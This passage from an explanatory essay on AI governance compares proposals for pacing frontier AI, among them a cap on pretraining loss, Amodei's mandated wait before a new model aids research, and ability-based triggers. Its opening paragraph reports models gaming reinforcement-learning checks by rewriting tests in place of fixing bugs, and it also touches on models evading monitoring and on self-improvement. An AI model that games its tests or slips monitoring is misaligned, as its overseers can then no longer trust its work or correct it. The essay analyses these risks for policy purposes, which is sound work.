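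Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies into more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Training environments, the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, reward whatever passes their checks. If a model is supposed to fix a bug but can edit the tests, it earns the same reward for rewriting the tests as for repairing the program, and training makes the cheating more common. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

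These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's wording, which includes "other measurements". Kaplan, for example, would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Tracking overall ability would have caught o3, and tracking the research speedup is directly relevant to the dispute over self-improvement.

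If Ivanov's estimate from open-weight models applies to the leading companies, a year under a cap on loss would leave the frontier a little less than six months behind where it would otherwise have been. Given his range of uncertainty, the delay would be between three and eight months.

Some of that delay might not last. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that laboratories would spend the time finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call such a stock of unused improvements an overhang. It could leak to competitors, or a company could apply all of it as soon as the limit ended and quickly return to its old path. They would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well. They also think a cap on loss may be far too weak, because later training alone might turn existing base models into an AI that outperforms human AI researchers.

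They still favour the cap because they think extra time is worth having unless the later spurt does more harm than the delay did good. Pachocki did not specify who would judge whether a company had crossed a limit, and they want a third party to do it. A third-party judge seems like the minimum, because many innocent changes can move the number.

If the sceptics are right that pretraining is near its floor, a cap of this kind would restrict companies very little, because none of them could go much below it anyway.

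### A wait before the next model

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing the improvement of AI so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and host outside evaluators with access like that of employees. The legislation would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and give the government a role in the overall pace. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

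Under the speed limit, a company that trains a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

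The wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, the work they do in a wait of w days would have taken w/s days with the new model, so they lose w(1 − 1/s) days.

| Speed-up from the new model | Days lost in a 14-day wait | Days lost in a 75-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times | 1.3 | 6.8 |
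| 1.2 times | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| 2 times | 7 | 37.5 |
| 10 times | 12.6 | 67.5 |

The law would delay a company by about a week per model if Naam is right that the self-improvement loop is weak, and by over a month if the loop is strong, which is when evaluators most need the time. Few other measures scale with the size of the problem.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait for each new generation of Claude is absurdly short. He had compared Amodei's September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes the 50 to 85. Even if it took six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days.

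Häggström is right that the voluntary wait does almost nothing to delay powerful AI. Its main value is that evaluators get two weeks to examine a model before it starts shaping its successor, and Anthropic gets practice in keeping such a rule. The 60 to 90 days in the proposed law would give evaluators a more realistic amount of time.

The plan may not become law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it was received coldly outside Anthropic. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, although he considers Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate. Both provisions would help if Congress wrote its rules around the wrong technology, since states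 could fix the gap sooner and courts could still hold careless companies responsible.

### If organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than the technology will. *AI as Normal Technology*, which two of them published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around them.

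In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether drug testing itself could be made faster, for instance by replacing some trials with computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change. They complain that enthusiasts ignore the length of trials, and that people who want to preserve existing institutions accept it without asking how to shorten it.

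The three are founding a non-profit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), to measure the benefits and harms of AI in use, study the disruption of jobs, and work out how institutions could adapt. They would also spend much more on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm from AI that somebody misuses or fails to control. Examples include hospitals that can work offline during a cyberattack and laboratories that check who is ordering dangerous DNA.

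If they are right, the date of an AI plateau matters less than most people think. Organisations would keep adopting existing AI abilities for many years after progress stopped, and a sudden leap in ability would take years to reach most of the economy. Building resilience is worthwhile in both cases.

Their argument is weaker for organisations that adapt quickly. A criminal with a new hacking tool needs no regulator's approval, and an AI laboratory can put its own model to work within days. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI had already sped up research there. Kapoor and colleagues reply that current agents can't yet do open-ended research. In their tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. That is good evidence that agents cannot replace researchers, but much weaker evidence about how much they can speed up the people they work with,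 which was METR's question.

### If progress stopped now

If AI abilities levelled off at every laboratory tomorrow, the chance that people lose control of a system far more capable than themselves would fall greatly, perhaps to almost nothing. Several other dangers would continue, and some would grow.

Companies have not yet released everything they have built. Anthropic's unreleased November model, for example, is well ahead of its best public one. Open-weight developers are some months behind the leaders and would probably catch up if the leaders stopped. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it or reliably stop them from removing its safeguards.

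The hardware cost of running today's best model would also fall to about a seventh in five years if AI chips kept improving at the current rate. Customers could then afford to let models reason for much longer, and software developers would keep improving the tools around them, so people could keep doing more with the same model for a while. That applies to fraud and hacking as much as to useful work.

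If AI progress plateaued, employers would still have years of automation to carry out with existing abilities. Companies have built data centres expecting continued growth, so a sudden plateau could also lead to a financial crash and to cuts in the teams that look after models already used by more than a billion people.

### Triggers tied to abilities

Some AI developers have committed to act when a model reaches a particular ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they specify in advance which abilities would be intolerably dangerous without safeguards. One example is helping people with only basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a commitment applies whether the ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. If progress stops before a model reaches that ability, the developer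 has spent money only on tests and planning.

To check for the weapons ability, a developer can ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without it, and compare how many succeed. The sample has to be large. Suppose 5 of 100 people succeed without the model and 12 of 100 succeed with it. The success rate has more than doubled, but the difference of 7 percentage points has a standard error of about 4, so it could be due to chance. A developer eager to release the model could treat that inconclusive result as a pass.

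The trigger also has to come early enough to leave time for a response. Suppose the danger begins at a time horizon of 1,000 hours, and suitable safeguards take a year to build. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so the trigger should be set at 100 hours. If they double every seven months, it could be set at about 300 hours. A planner who doesn't know which pace will hold should use the lower figure, since acting a few months early does much less harm than acting too late.

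Other triggers are harder to define. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. But AI already writes much of the code for new models, and even METR could not be sure how much of Anthropic's progress was due to AI. Without an agreed numerical threshold, each company could decide that the time to slow down had not yet come. Kaplan's proposed measure of how much AI speeds up research would be a start.

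More generally, a test can rule out a dangerous ability only if models still fail it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how GPQA, a set of science questions, went from extremely challenging in early 2024 to nearly solved about a year later. A high score on an easy test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but the test can no longer serve as evidence that the model is safe. Companies therefore need to decide beforehand what they will do when no available test can settle the question. The cautious rule is to treat the model as having the ability until somebody shows otherwise. This rule gives a company that wants to release the model a reason to pay for harder tests.
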